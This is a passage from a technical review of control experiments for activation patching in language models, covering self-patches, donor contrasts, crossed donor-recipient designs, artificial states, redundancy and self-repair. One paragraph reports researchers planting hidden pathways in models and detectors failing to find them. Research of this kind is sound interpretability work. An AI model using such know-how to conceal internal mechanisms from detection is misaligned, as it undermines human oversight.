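| Matched length and position | Similar donors happen to have more similar lengths or token positions | The gap between similar and dissimilar donors disappears after matching |
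| Matched word overlap | Similar donors have more words in common with the recipient | The gap disappears after matching |
| Another site | The gap would appear wherever the swap took place | The same gap appears at a site that should not matter |
| Untrained model | The architecture and the tokens produce the gap without any learning | A model with random weights has the same gap |

### Self-patches and what they miss

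A self-patch gave a clear result in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026), which used a trained linear map to convert hidden states from Pythia-160M into the coordinates of Pythia-410M. The study then replaced Pythia-410M's own states at one layer with the converted ones while the model answered 396 multi-step reasoning questions. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right word or phrase.

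| What the researchers inserted | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.84% |
| The larger model's own states | 8.84% |
| Converted states | 0.25% |
| Converted states, rescaled to normal length | 0.76% |
| Converted states from the wrong question | 0.52% |
| Random vectors of normal length | 0.00% |
| Zeros | 0.25% |

Inserting the model's own states left the score unchanged. The difference from the normal run had a confidence interval of zero width, so the two runs must have had the same result on every question. The insertion code therefore did not cause the drop in score in the other conditions.

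In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, Shan (2026) used four no-op interventions for this check: adding a vector of zeros, applying an operation that changes nothing, replacing a state with itself during the run, and replacing it with a copy saved earlier. Only the last tests whether saving and loading a state alters it. Shan ran them with deterministic computation switched on, and all 1,344 effects were exactly zero. Without deterministic computation, rounding can produce small differences, and any divergence smaller than the largest self-patch divergence can't be distinguished from noise.

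A self-patch cannot detect every error. Code that never inserts anything would pass, as would code that saves and inserts states at the same wrong position. Swapping in the donor's whole residual stream after one layer must produce the donor's output, so this test would expose code that never inserts anything.

### Random vectors of the same size

When Zhang and Xin replaced the model's states with random vectors of normal length, the model could not answer any question. They correctly conclude that the right length alone is not enough to preserve accuracy. But the comparison can't show what the converted states contained, because every complete replacement except the self-patch brought accuracy close to zero. The scores correspond to one correct answer in 396 for converted states from the right question, three in 396 with rescaling, and about two in 383 for states from the wrong question.

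States from the right question did not work measurably better than states from the wrong question. They should have if the match between state and question carried a remaining signal, as Zhang and Xin infer from the failure of the wrong-question states. The converted states had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to the real ones after both were scaled to length 1, so this is another case of close vectors that are not interchangeable.

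Replacing a state by degrees avoids a result in which every condition fails. The researchers behind *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, who copied states from worked solutions into prompts that ask for a direct answer, turned the donor state $h$ towards a random direction while keeping its length:

$$\tilde{h} = \|h\|\left(\alpha\,\hat{h} + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;\hat{u}\right)$$

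Here $\hat{h}$ is the direction of the donor state, $\hat{u}$ is a random direction at right angles to it, and $\alpha$ is the cosine similarity between the altered state and the original. The experiment repeated about 65,000 patches in Llama-3.1-8B, all of which had originally led to the correct answer.

| Cosine similarity to the donor state | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
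| Patches that still gave the correct answer | 100% | 82.5% | 67.0% | 33.3% | 20.7% |

The steady decline shows that the direction of the state matters. The researchers also estimate that disturbance in general accounts for about a fifth of the effect, but this figure is hard to interpret. The control covers only successful patches, so the score of 100% is guaranteed. Across all patches, the average success rate was between about 20% and 31%, depending on the depth of the layer. To measure how much of that comes from disturbance, the experimenter would have to insert random vectors at every site, including those where the real state had failed. The researchers excluded these sites because noise could turn some failures into successes by chance, but a control should measure how often that happens.

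A random vector also can't rule out the possibility that the inserted state only makes the model work through the problem, which is already in the prompt, instead of answering at once. Patched runs that wrote out a full solution were correct 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for those that gave only a final answer. Inserting a state from the worked solution to a different problem would test this explanation. If that worked nearly as well, the inserted state would carry a way of answering rather than the solution to the problem. In the Pythia-410M experiment on facts about countries, a donor about a different fact did work almost as well as one about the same fact.

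"The same size" can also mean two things. Zhang and Xin matched the length of the whole state. For a swap, it is usually fairer to match the distance that the swap moves the recipient's state:

$$h_{\text{random}} = h_x + \|h_y - h_x\|\,\hat{u}$$

Replacing a state with a random vector of the same length can move it much farther than replacing it with a real donor state. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) compared the states that 3,000 prompts produced at the same position in layer 25 of Google's Gemma 3 27B. The middle 90% of the cosine similarities lay between 0.998 and 1.000. Two states of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.998 are about 6% of that length apart. A random vector of the same length is nearly at right angles to both, so it is about 141% of that length away. It would move the state more than 20 times as far as a real donor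 would, and could do far more damage for that reason alone. The random vector might also be a state that no ordinary input produces, which calls for further checks.

### The donor contrast

In the following example, an experimenter swaps states at one site and averages the divergence over the same set of recipients. The numbers are invented.

| Intervention | Swap divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| Self-patch | 0.00 |
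| Similar donor | 0.30 |
| Random direction, same distance | 0.40 |
| Dissimilar donor | 0.45 |

The self-patch shows that the code works. It would be wrong to attribute all of the 0.45 nats to the dissimilar donor's different meaning, because a donor with the same meaning already changes the output by 0.30. The donor contrast is the difference between the two:

$$D_{\text{dissimilar}} - D_{\text{similar}} = 0.45 - 0.30 = 0.15 \text{ nats}$$

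Two thirds of the original figure does not depend on the property that distinguishes the two kinds of donor. We can attribute the remaining 0.15 to meaning only if the donors are otherwise comparable, for example in length and wording.

A disturbance in a random direction changes the output by 0.40 nats, so the output is sensitive to noise at this site, and the 0.45 nats for dissimilar donors is unremarkable. Similar donors change the output less than random noise of the same size, which suggests that their states preserve something the recipient's run depends on. If the random result had been 0.02 nats, the output would be insensitive to noise at this site, and the effects of both kinds of donor would have to come from the particular directions in which their states differ from the recipient's.

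But the random result cannot replace either donor's result in the subtraction. Subtracting it from the dissimilar donor's divergence would leave 0.05 nats, which is not an estimate of the effect of meaning. Real donors differ from the recipient in wording, topic, grammar and position, and the model has learned to use many of these differences. A random vector represents none of them. Most of it may lie in directions that have no effect on later layers, so that it changes the output less than an irrelevant donor would. It may also change the output more, by producing a state that never occurred in training.

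Shan's experiment shows how much the choice of control can matter. It used the numbers 0 to 15 and the letters a to p, each treated as a loop in which the first symbol follows the last. For each number, Shan took the state of Qwen2.5-7B on a prompt for the previous number and subtracted its state on a prompt for the next number. Shan then added this difference to the model's state on a prompt for the next letter. For example, the difference computed for the number 3 was added to the state on a prompt for the letter after "i". If the difference carried the change from "next" to "previous", the model's preference should shift from "j" to "h". The reverse transfer added differences computed from letters to the model's states on number prompts. This method needs the same controls as copying a donor's whole state, even though it only adds a difference to the recipient's state.

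Each real difference had 32 random directions and one wrong-operation difference as controls, all with the same length as the real one. On a scale from 0 (no shift) to 1 (the full gap between the two operations), the average shift was 0.554 for the real differences, about 0.034 for the random ones and about 0.287 for the wrong operation. This means 94% of the effect looks specific to the operation when the random directions are the baseline, but only 48% does when the wrong operation is.

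Part of the wrong-operation effect may come from overlap between the three operations, which were next, previous and mirror image. A difference such as "mirror image minus next" subtracts the state for "next", and that alone could make "j" less likely relative to "h", even though the difference contains nothing about "previous". Shan therefore does not attribute the whole effect to the operation. The margin over the wrong operation was 0.375 in one direction between the two sets of symbols and 0.159 in the other.

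Using 32 random directions makes the random average more precise, but the number of independent cases is still only the 16 symbols. The result also comes from a search over 36 combinations of wording, symbols and operations, which Shan fixed in advance and tested on two separate sets of prompts. Five combinations passed on the first set and three on the second, but only the one behind this result passed on both.

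### Changing one state at a time

A shuffled donor can also test one component of a larger swap. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) studied prompts that give a familiar word a temporary meaning. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and then asks for a word related to "doctor", so the familiar association with "hospital" competes with the new meaning. A neutral version replaces "doctor" with a word that has only weak associations, such as "class", and keeps everything else the same.

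For the swaps, Wang tested five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on definitions that gave a word its opposite meaning, such as "small" meaning "big". The familiar word lowered the models' preference for the new meaning over the old one. Wang then copied three states from the neutral version: those at the defined word, at its new meaning in the definition, and at the word's later mention. This restored 92% to 106% of the lost preference.

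Such high figures are partly expected, because the two prompts differ only at the defined word and its later mention, and in three of the models the swap took place in layer 2 or 3. As Wang notes, patching these two positions so early comes close to replacing the words. The state at the new meaning is more interesting because that word is the same in both prompts.

Wang kept the states at the defined word and its later mention, and replaced only the state at the new meaning with one from another test item. Recovery fell for every item tested. This rules out the explanation that any state from a neutral prompt would work at that position. It does not show that the state must come from the right definition, because the other item would usually have had a different word there. Using a state from a prompt where the same word has a different role would separate the effect of the word from that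 of its context.

In this control, states from the wrong item still lowered the logit of the familiar association, but they lowered the logit of the new meaning much more than the correct states did. An experimenter who tracked only the familiar association would have concluded that the wrong states worked.

### Same answer or same computation

Two inputs may appear similar in these experiments because they require the same computation or because they have the same answer. To tell which, an experimenter can use donors that share only the computation or only the answer with the recipient. Suppose the recipient is "What is 4 + 5?" and the swapped state carries information about either the computation or the answer, but not both. The table gives the expected answer after each swap.

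| What the state carries | Donor "What is 3 × 3?" | Donor "What is 2 + 6?" |
|---|---|---|
| The operation | 4 × 5 = 20 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| The answer | 9 | 8 |
| The two numbers | 3 + 3 = 6 | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| Nothing the model uses | 9 | 9 |

Both donors are needed. An answer of 9 after the first swap could mean that the state carries the answer or that it carries nothing useful, and an answer of 8 after the second could mean that it carries the answer or the two numbers. Together, the two donors give a different pair of results in each row.

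In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) applied such controls to attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and clock times. Quirke first looked for heads whose removal damaged one kind of task much more than the others, and ran the full set of transfer controls on roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task.

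Clock times in Qwen2.5-7B seemed a promising case. Removing five selected heads reduced the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring the leading head's own activations over the prompt reversed 82% of the damage from removing it. Quirke then copied this head's activations from prompts that add hours to a time into prompts that subtract them. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, making it more than three times as likely.

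The increase was even larger, at 1.338, when the donor and the recipient required the same operation. Without this control, the original result would have looked like a transfer of addition. The control swap also reduced the share of prompts on which the correct answer ranked first from 62.5% to 50%, and made answers in the wrong format more likely. Quirke concludes that the head carried broad information about the donor's prompt rather than the operation. This is not very surprising, because the head is in the first layer, where it can only combine information about individual tokens. The real donor had no advantage over the control, but the figures have no confidence intervals, so we can't conclude that the control was reliably stronger.

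Quirke's main results include eight heads or sets of heads whose activations repaired most of the damage when restored over the prompt, but none of them transferred the computation. In five cases, the donor's state had almost no effect or a negative one, and self-patches in one of the comparison tasks confirmed that the patching itself was stable. In the other three, the donor's answer became more likely, but the controls also had broad effects. Without the controls, these three cases would have been false positives.

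An effect that grows with the intervention's strength isn't sufficient evidence either. Quirke found a subspace of one Qwen head that seemed to carry comparisons such as "largest" and "smallest". Adding the donor's component in that subspace at strengths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 0.067, 0.127 and 0.222. But donors with the same answer and a different task could produce similar shifts. Even the strongest intervention changed none of the answers on ten prompts where the model was nearly undecided.

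When a transfer fails, the method may be at fault. A positive control tests this by running a transfer that should work. Quirke took an average direction computed from examples of a task and added it to prompts that left the task open. This raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, adding the same direction never worked. So the method can supply a missing instruction, but this control does not show that it could override an existing one.

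Quirke also trained three very small models to add or subtract depending on a cue. In one, the intervention raised the rate of switching to the other operation from 4% to 94%. The strongest control of the same length reached 33%, so even in a model built for the purpose, a high success rate needs to be compared with a control. The other two models had not stored the cue in a form the method could use, and Quirke treats their results as inconclusive. Similarly, none of the conditions in Zhang and Xin's study clearly improved on the normal run, so it is uncertain whether their task could have detected a useful transfer.

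### Crossing donors with recipients

Some donors may disrupt any run more than others do. If all the recipients are of one kind, this difference is easy to mistake for a difference in how similar the donors are to the recipients. Kumaran and colleagues avoided the problem by pairing each of two kinds of donor with each of two kinds of recipient.

They wanted to know when a model works out how confident it is in an answer. Gemma 3 27B received trivia questions together with its own earlier answers, and rated each answer on a scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The researchers suspected that the model stores its confidence at the line break right after the answer, before the prompt asks for a rating. They swapped the state at this line break between prompts with high and low ratings, which gives four conditions:

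- a high-confidence recipient with a high-confidence donor
- a high-confidence recipient with a low-confidence donor
- a low-confidence recipient with a low-confidence donor
- a low-confidence recipient with a high-confidence donor

Every swap inserts a state from another question, which may itself disturb the run. Swaps between prompts with similar ratings measure this disturbance. The researchers used the same 400 high-confidence and 400 low-confidence recipients with both kinds of donor, so an unusual recipient could not affect only one side of the comparison.

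Donors of the opposite kind moved the rating towards their own level more than donors of the same kind did, lowering it for high-confidence recipients and raising it for low-confidence ones. The effect was largest at layer 26. If the state had carried only the content of the question and answer, the shift should not have depended on the donor's rating. The effect was less balanced in Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning first, where it came mainly from high-confidence donors in low-confidence recipients. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that this is because the model gives high ratings to nearly everything. The Gemma sample is smaller than it appears, since there were only 221 low-confidence prompts and the researchers drew some of them repeatedly to reach 400.

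The same design works for swap divergence. With $H$ and $L$ for the two kinds of input and $\bar{D}$ for the average divergence, each kind of recipient has its own donor contrast:

$$C_H = \bar{D}(H\leftarrow L) - \bar{D}(H\leftarrow H) \qquad C_L = \bar{D}(L\leftarrow H) - \bar{D}(L\leftarrow L)$$

Suppose that high-confidence recipients have a divergence of 0.20 nats with $H$ donors and 0.40 with $L$ donors. The contrast $C_H$ is 0.20, which looks like evidence that the site separates the two kinds. The low-confidence recipients can support or undermine this reading:

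| Invented result for low-confidence recipients | $H$ donor | $L$ donor | $C_L$ | Average of $C_H$ and $C_L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each kind is closer to its own | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| $L$ donors disrupt every run more | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0 |

The experimenter should report both contrasts as well as their average, because the average can be positive even when the effect is large in one kind of recipient and absent in the other. Kumaran and colleagues also had the advantage of a directional measure, since a rating can go up or down.

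### Matching length, position and wording

Crossed donors can still differ in other respects. For instance, if low-confidence answers tend to be longer, a low-confidence donor might have its line break at a later position, and the swap would transfer that difference too. Kumaran and colleagues therefore chose donors from the same length bands as their recipients. The question-length bands matched in every case, and the answer-length bands matched in 94% to 100% of cases. On average, the questions still differed by about 1.5 to 2.7 tokens and the answers by 0.3 to 0.5.

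Word overlap also needs to be controlled. "What is the capital of Japan?" shares more words with the recipient "What is the capital of France?" than the paraphrase "Which city is the French capital?" does. If activations from the paraphrase changed the output more than activations from the question about Japan, the paraphrase's different wording could be the reason.

"Which city is the Japanese capital?" is a better dissimilar donor. It differs from the paraphrase in only one word and shares just as many words with the recipient, so a gap between the two donors' results can't come from word overlap or the form of the question. The gap could still come from the country's name alone, so the experiment would need many countries and, ideally, some questions whose answer stays the same when the country changes.

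Another control is to intervene at a different position. Kumaran and colleagues repeated their swaps at the token immediately after the line break and found no such effect. In a related experiment, they damaged the model's representation of the answer and then restored the original state at a single position. Restoring it at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, but restoring it at the next token recovered none (−1.4%).

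A simple classifier or regression trained on the states at that next token can still predict the confidence rating, so the control site contains the information even though changing the state there doesn't affect the rating. An experimenter building a similarity measure therefore can't choose a control site by checking which activations lack the property. A site where no swap has any effect is also a weak test for general disruption. Swaps between prompts with similar ratings are a better test, because they disturb the run at the site that affects the rating.

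### Minimum controls for three claims

Two inputs are interchangeable at a site if swapping their activations there has no important effect on the output. A swap at a site the model doesn't use also causes little divergence, which can make unrelated inputs look interchangeable. The experimenter therefore needs at least a self-patch, swaps in both directions, and patches from unrelated donors of similar length at the same site. If the unrelated donors don't clearly change the output, a small divergence at that site isn't evidence that two inputs are alike.

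The experimenter should also set the largest acceptable divergence in advance and show that the upper end of the confidence interval lies below it, since a statistically non-significant swap effect is not enough. Quirke did something similar for another kind of null result. In a test with two-step arithmetic, none of 32 interventions in each direction produced the donor's answer, which put the upper limit at 10.9%, well below the 30% that Quirke had chosen as a meaningful effect. In the invented example above, the similar donors were closer to the recipients than the dissimilar donors were, but they still changed the output by 0.30 nats, and few experimenters would call them interchangeable.

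To claim that two inputs differ in a particular respect, an experimenter needs evidence that the named property is responsible for the difference. This requires at least a self-patch and a donor-by-recipient design in which the donors match in length, position and word overlap. If the property is a computation, the experimenter also needs donors with the same answer but a different computation, and donors with the same computation but different wording. A random direction of the same size is also useful because it shows how sensitive the site is, but it cannot replace any of these donors. If the swap has no effect, the experimenter needs a positive control before concluding that the inputs do not differ.

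To test whether swap divergence ranks pairs of inputs better than embeddings do, the experimenter should use both to predict the same outcome on the same pairs. That outcome must not be part of either measure. Agreement between the model's full responses to related questions would be suitable, but the next-token distribution would favour swap divergence, especially in late layers. The experimenter should also choose the intervention site using separate inputs and adjust both rankings for length and word overlap.

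The same comparison should include activation distance at the chosen site and the divergence between the two normal outputs, both of which take less compute to measure. If either predicts the outcome as well as swap divergence does, the swaps have added nothing. Finally, the experimenter should repeat the swaps in an untrained model of the same size, as researchers have done with alignment maps. If the untrained model's swap divergences rank the pairs in nearly the same order as the trained model's, the advantage over embeddings comes from the tokens and the architecture rather than from training.

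## Artificial states and hidden compensation

A swap can pass its controls and still mislead an experimenter about whether two inputs are similar. It can suggest a false difference if the patched run contains a combination of states that no input produces, and that combination changes the output. It can suggest a false similarity if the output stays the same even though the states differ in ways the model uses. This can happen because another component carries the same information, later layers offset the change, or the effect would appear only on another prompt or at a later token.

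### Combinations that no input produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, describe a layer that computes a score from four numbers:

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

The sign of the score determines the class. On every ordinary input, $h_1$ equals $h_2$, so the two cancel and only $h_3$ and $h_4$ affect the score. Suppose the recipient's state is (1, 1, 1, 1), which scores 1, and the donor's is (3, 3, −1, −1), which scores −1. Copying only $h_2$ gives (1, 3, 1, 1), which also scores −1. The output now matches the donor's, so the transfer score would be 1, even though $h_2$ never affects the class in an ordinary run.

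Copying $h_1$ and $h_2$ together reveals the error, because the score then stays at 1. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in real models, but other partial swaps can also create artificial states. If the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin, two of them are $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, about $1.41r$ from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the coordinate axes avoid this for every pair of states.

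Swapping the whole residual stream at one position inserts a vector from a real run, so that vector is always natural. But later layers combine it with the recipient's states at other positions, and there may be no input that produces that combination. A distance check on the inserted vector alone can't detect this, so the experimenter would have to check the states in later layers, after attention has mixed information from the two runs.

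Grant and colleagues examined three methods in Llama-based models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to find out how common artificial states are: adding the difference between two average states, rebuilding states from a set of learned features, and swapping subspaces with a version of DAS. They matched each altered state with a natural state it was meant to resemble, then compared the two sets using the Earth Mover's Distance, which is roughly the smallest average distance the points in one set have to move to match the other. With all three methods, the altered states were farther from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural states was. The researchers do not conclude that results from these methods are wrong, since some departures are irrelevant to what an experimenter wants to show.

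### Harmless and pernicious departures

Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it lies in the behavioural null-space, the set of changes that the rest of the network ignores. If $\psi$ is the computation that follows the site and $X$ is a set of natural states, the null-space is

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{v : \psi(x+v) = \psi(x) \text{ for all } x \in X\}$$

Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim being made. A change that alters an intermediate layer but cancels out before the output could invalidate a claim about that layer, though not a claim about the output.

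A departure is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but affects the output after the intervention. Grant and colleagues construct a network with three units, each of which outputs zero if its total is negative:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5) \qquad u_3 = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

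The network predicts class A if the sum of the units is positive. Natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and natural B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The intervention adds the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B state.

| State | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
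| B: both states | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shifted B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifted states lead to the intended prediction, A. One does so through $u_3$, which no natural state activates, and the other through $u_1$, which a natural A state also activates. The hidden pathway therefore explains only one of the two apparent successes.

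Grant and colleagues suggest moving an altered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states and checking whether the effect remains. In this example it disappears, which they take as confirmation that the departure from natural states caused it. But both shifted states move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A states, which scores zero, so the test also removes the effect that used a natural unit. A network can process a mixture of natural states differently from any of the states in it. Recording which units are active separates the two cases here, though in a large model many units will differ between any two runs.

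Researchers have also planted hidden pathways in language models to see whether learned interventions use them. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that 0.2% to 7% of successful DAS interventions on subject–verb agreement worked mainly through such pathways in GPT-2, compared with 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. In a gender task, DAS still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples with some kinds of pathway when the researchers excluded the subspace that actually carried the variable. These figures show how readily DAS uses hidden pathways when they exist, not how common they are in unmodified models. The problem mainly concerns learned subspaces, because an ordinary swap doesn't search for a subspace as DAS does.

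### Training swaps to produce more natural states

Grant and colleagues reduce these departures with an extra training loss for DAS. Suppose that a swap should combine the donor's value of one variable with the recipient's value of another. The researchers collect natural states from inputs that have both values and average them to obtain a target, $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$. For an altered state $\hat{h}$, the counterfactual latent (CL) loss is

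$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat{h} - h_{\mathrm{CL}}\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{\mathrm{CL}})$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DAS}} + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}$$

The DAS loss rewards the predicted output, while the CL loss rewards closeness to the target. In a 7-billion-parameter model, small values of $\varepsilon$ reduced the Earth Mover's Distance without lowering the IIA.

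The researchers also tested a version that applies the loss only within the subspaces that carry the variables, using a small network and artificial data with ten classes. Training on this loss alone reduced the distance from 0.032 with ordinary DAS to 0.007, while IIA remained above 99%. This training also gave better results when they learned the subspace on one group of classes and tested it on another. Across 30 training runs, a larger distance went with a lower IIA on the new group and accounted for 73% of the variance.

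Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden pathway may remain even after the distance is reduced. The method also needs examples of every combination of values, and the researchers had to generate extra ones for the language model. The method's targets are averages, so they can have the same problem as the average A state in the three-unit network. A swap of the whole state has no alignment map to train, so the experimenter can only choose a different donor or site.

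### Measuring distance from natural states

An experimenter can also check altered states after the swap. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, describes such a check in a software library for reward models, which give a response a single quality score. The library estimates the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of a component's natural activations, then calculates the Mahalanobis distance of a patched activation $a$:

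$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

This distance gives less weight to movement in directions where natural activations vary widely. The library flags an activation if $D$ exceeds 2. It calls a flagged swap pernicious if the effect on the score is at least 10% of the original difference between the two responses, and harmless otherwise. The reliability score is the share of tested components without a pernicious result, and the library warns the user if it is below 0.7. With 64 components, 20 pernicious results would trigger the warning.

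Nadaf reports no experiment that tests these thresholds, and the threshold of 2 is hard to justify. In one dimension, about 5% of normally distributed values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, but the average squared Mahalanobis distance equals the number of dimensions. Activations in the models Nadaf studied have 4,096 dimensions, so a typical natural activation would have a distance of about 64. If the library's covariance estimate is accurate, it should therefore flag nearly all natural activations. With fewer than 4,096 examples, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse unless it is adjusted.

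The 10% threshold also does not measure perniciousness in Grant and colleagues' sense, because a genuine transfer can have a large effect and a hidden pathway can have a small effect on the tested prompt. They propose a more direct test, in which the experimenter isolates the part of the altered state that departs from nearby natural states, adds it to many other natural states, and checks whether any output changes by more than a chosen tolerance. The result still depends on how many neighbours and test states the experimenter uses.

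Comparing departures with natural variation at least avoids a universal threshold. Kumaran and colleagues did this in their confidence experiments. Their altered states had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and were between 91% and 110% of their length. The lengths were within the natural range, but the directions may not have been, because the natural range for cosine similarity started at 0.997. The comparison with the neighbouring control token is more convincing, because departures there were about as large but swaps had no such effect.

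*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), which studies models made by merging others, reports movements of at most 0.60 of the natural spread between prompts, even in late layers. It still doesn't treat unchanged behaviour as enough to rule out hidden effects. Small movements don't rule out hidden pathways either. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, every detector performed at chance on the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B when the planted pathways used activations within the natural range.

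### When another component carries the same information

Redundancy can make a swap appear to have no effect. Suppose components A and B each store a 1 on the recipient and a 0 on the donor, and the model outputs 1 if either component stores a 1. Swapping only one component leaves the output at 1 because the other still stores a 1. Swapping both changes the output to 0. An experimenter who tests the components separately would call the inputs interchangeable at each one.

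Swapping in the opposite direction also exposes this redundancy, but it doesn't expose every kind of redundancy. For example, the table includes a model that needs at least two of three components to store a 1.

| Rule for output 1 | Components swapped | Recipient all 1s, donor all 0s | Recipient all 0s, donor all 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | One | Stays at 1 | Changes to 1 |
| A or B | Both | Changes to 0 | Changes to 1 |
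| At least two of A, B and C | One | Stays at 1 | Stays at 0 |
| At least two of A, B and C | Two | Changes to 0 | Changes to 1 |

With the two-out-of-three rule, only a joint swap reveals the difference. If $\Delta$ is the change in the output, the interaction between A and B is

$$I_{AB} = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

For the OR rule in the direction that hides the redundancy, the two individual changes are zero and the joint change has size 1, so the interaction also has size 1. GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. A joint swap can also replace so much that the architecture guarantees the donor's output.

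Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found a real case of hidden compensation in GPT-2 Small's name-completion task. They set components to zero instead of swapping them. The correct name originally had a logit advantage of 2.57 over the other name, and removing three heads that copy the correct name changed this by only 0.28. Removing these heads together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

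Their method narrows the search by starting with a known group of components. It measures how much each remaining head matters before and after removing that group, then ranks the heads by the increase. The ranking identified the backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other groups of three heads that caused similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40. Backups therefore depend on which components an experimenter removes as well as on how much damage the removal does.

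Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups cannot be detected without such a removal. A backup that has no effect in the intact model can have the same activation, gradient and individual effect as an irrelevant component. The experimenter therefore needs to know some of the primary components already. With swaps, one could replace the primary heads' states with the donor's, then test whether swapping another head has a larger effect than before. Each inserted state would be natural, unlike a head set to zero, but the combination might still be artificial.

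A missing effect doesn't always mean that another component has compensated. In one of Nadaf's examples, the final MLP contributed 5.60 units to the difference between two scores, but patching the late MLPs had almost no effect. Nadaf attributes this to parallel paths, but only rescaling and the scoring step follow the final MLP, so no later component could take over. The library matches positions from the beginning of each text, so it doesn't patch the last token if the recipient is longer than the donor. The score depends only on that token, so replacing the final MLP's output at earlier positions can't change the score. This may explain the result better than parallel paths do.

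### How later layers offset a change

Later components can also compensate for an intervention, which reduces its effect. Researchers first noticed this self-repair in the name-completion task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) then found that disabling one attention layer in a language model could cause another to compensate. In GPT-2 Small, some of the repair comes from heads that normally reduce the probability of a name that earlier heads have copied. When the copying heads stop working, these heads have less to suppress. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), two of these suppressing heads account for 39% of the repair after three copying heads are removed.

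Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the search to ordinary text and several model families. They replaced a head's output with its output on an unrelated text, in effect a swap with an unrelated donor. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly between tokens, sometimes exceeding the direct contribution that was lost.

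Even the rescaling before the unembedding can cause repair. The model divides the stream by a number $S$ that depends on its length. If a swap in the last layer changes that number to $S'$ and nothing else responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_{\text{direct}}$$

Suppose that the original logit is 15, the swap removes a direct contribution of 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of the repair they observed. In GPT-2 XL, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found 0.97 logits of repair after removing ten heads. Increased contributions from the remaining components accounted for 0.51 logits, and weaker suppression and rescaling accounted for the rest.

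Researchers disagree about whether these components switch on after damage or work the same way all the time. Rushing and Nanda considered a single explanation unlikely. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose that many of these components are counterweights, which oppose a signal in every run and oppose it less when it becomes weaker. In each of four models that judge whether statements are true, they identified one or two neurons that accounted for 53% to 57% of the judgement. They then moved these neurons in steps from their normal values ($\lambda = 1$) to their values on a statement of the opposite kind ($\lambda = -1$, an ordinary swap).

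If a backup switched on, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues instead found that the contribution $E$ of a later component $r$ followed a nearly straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

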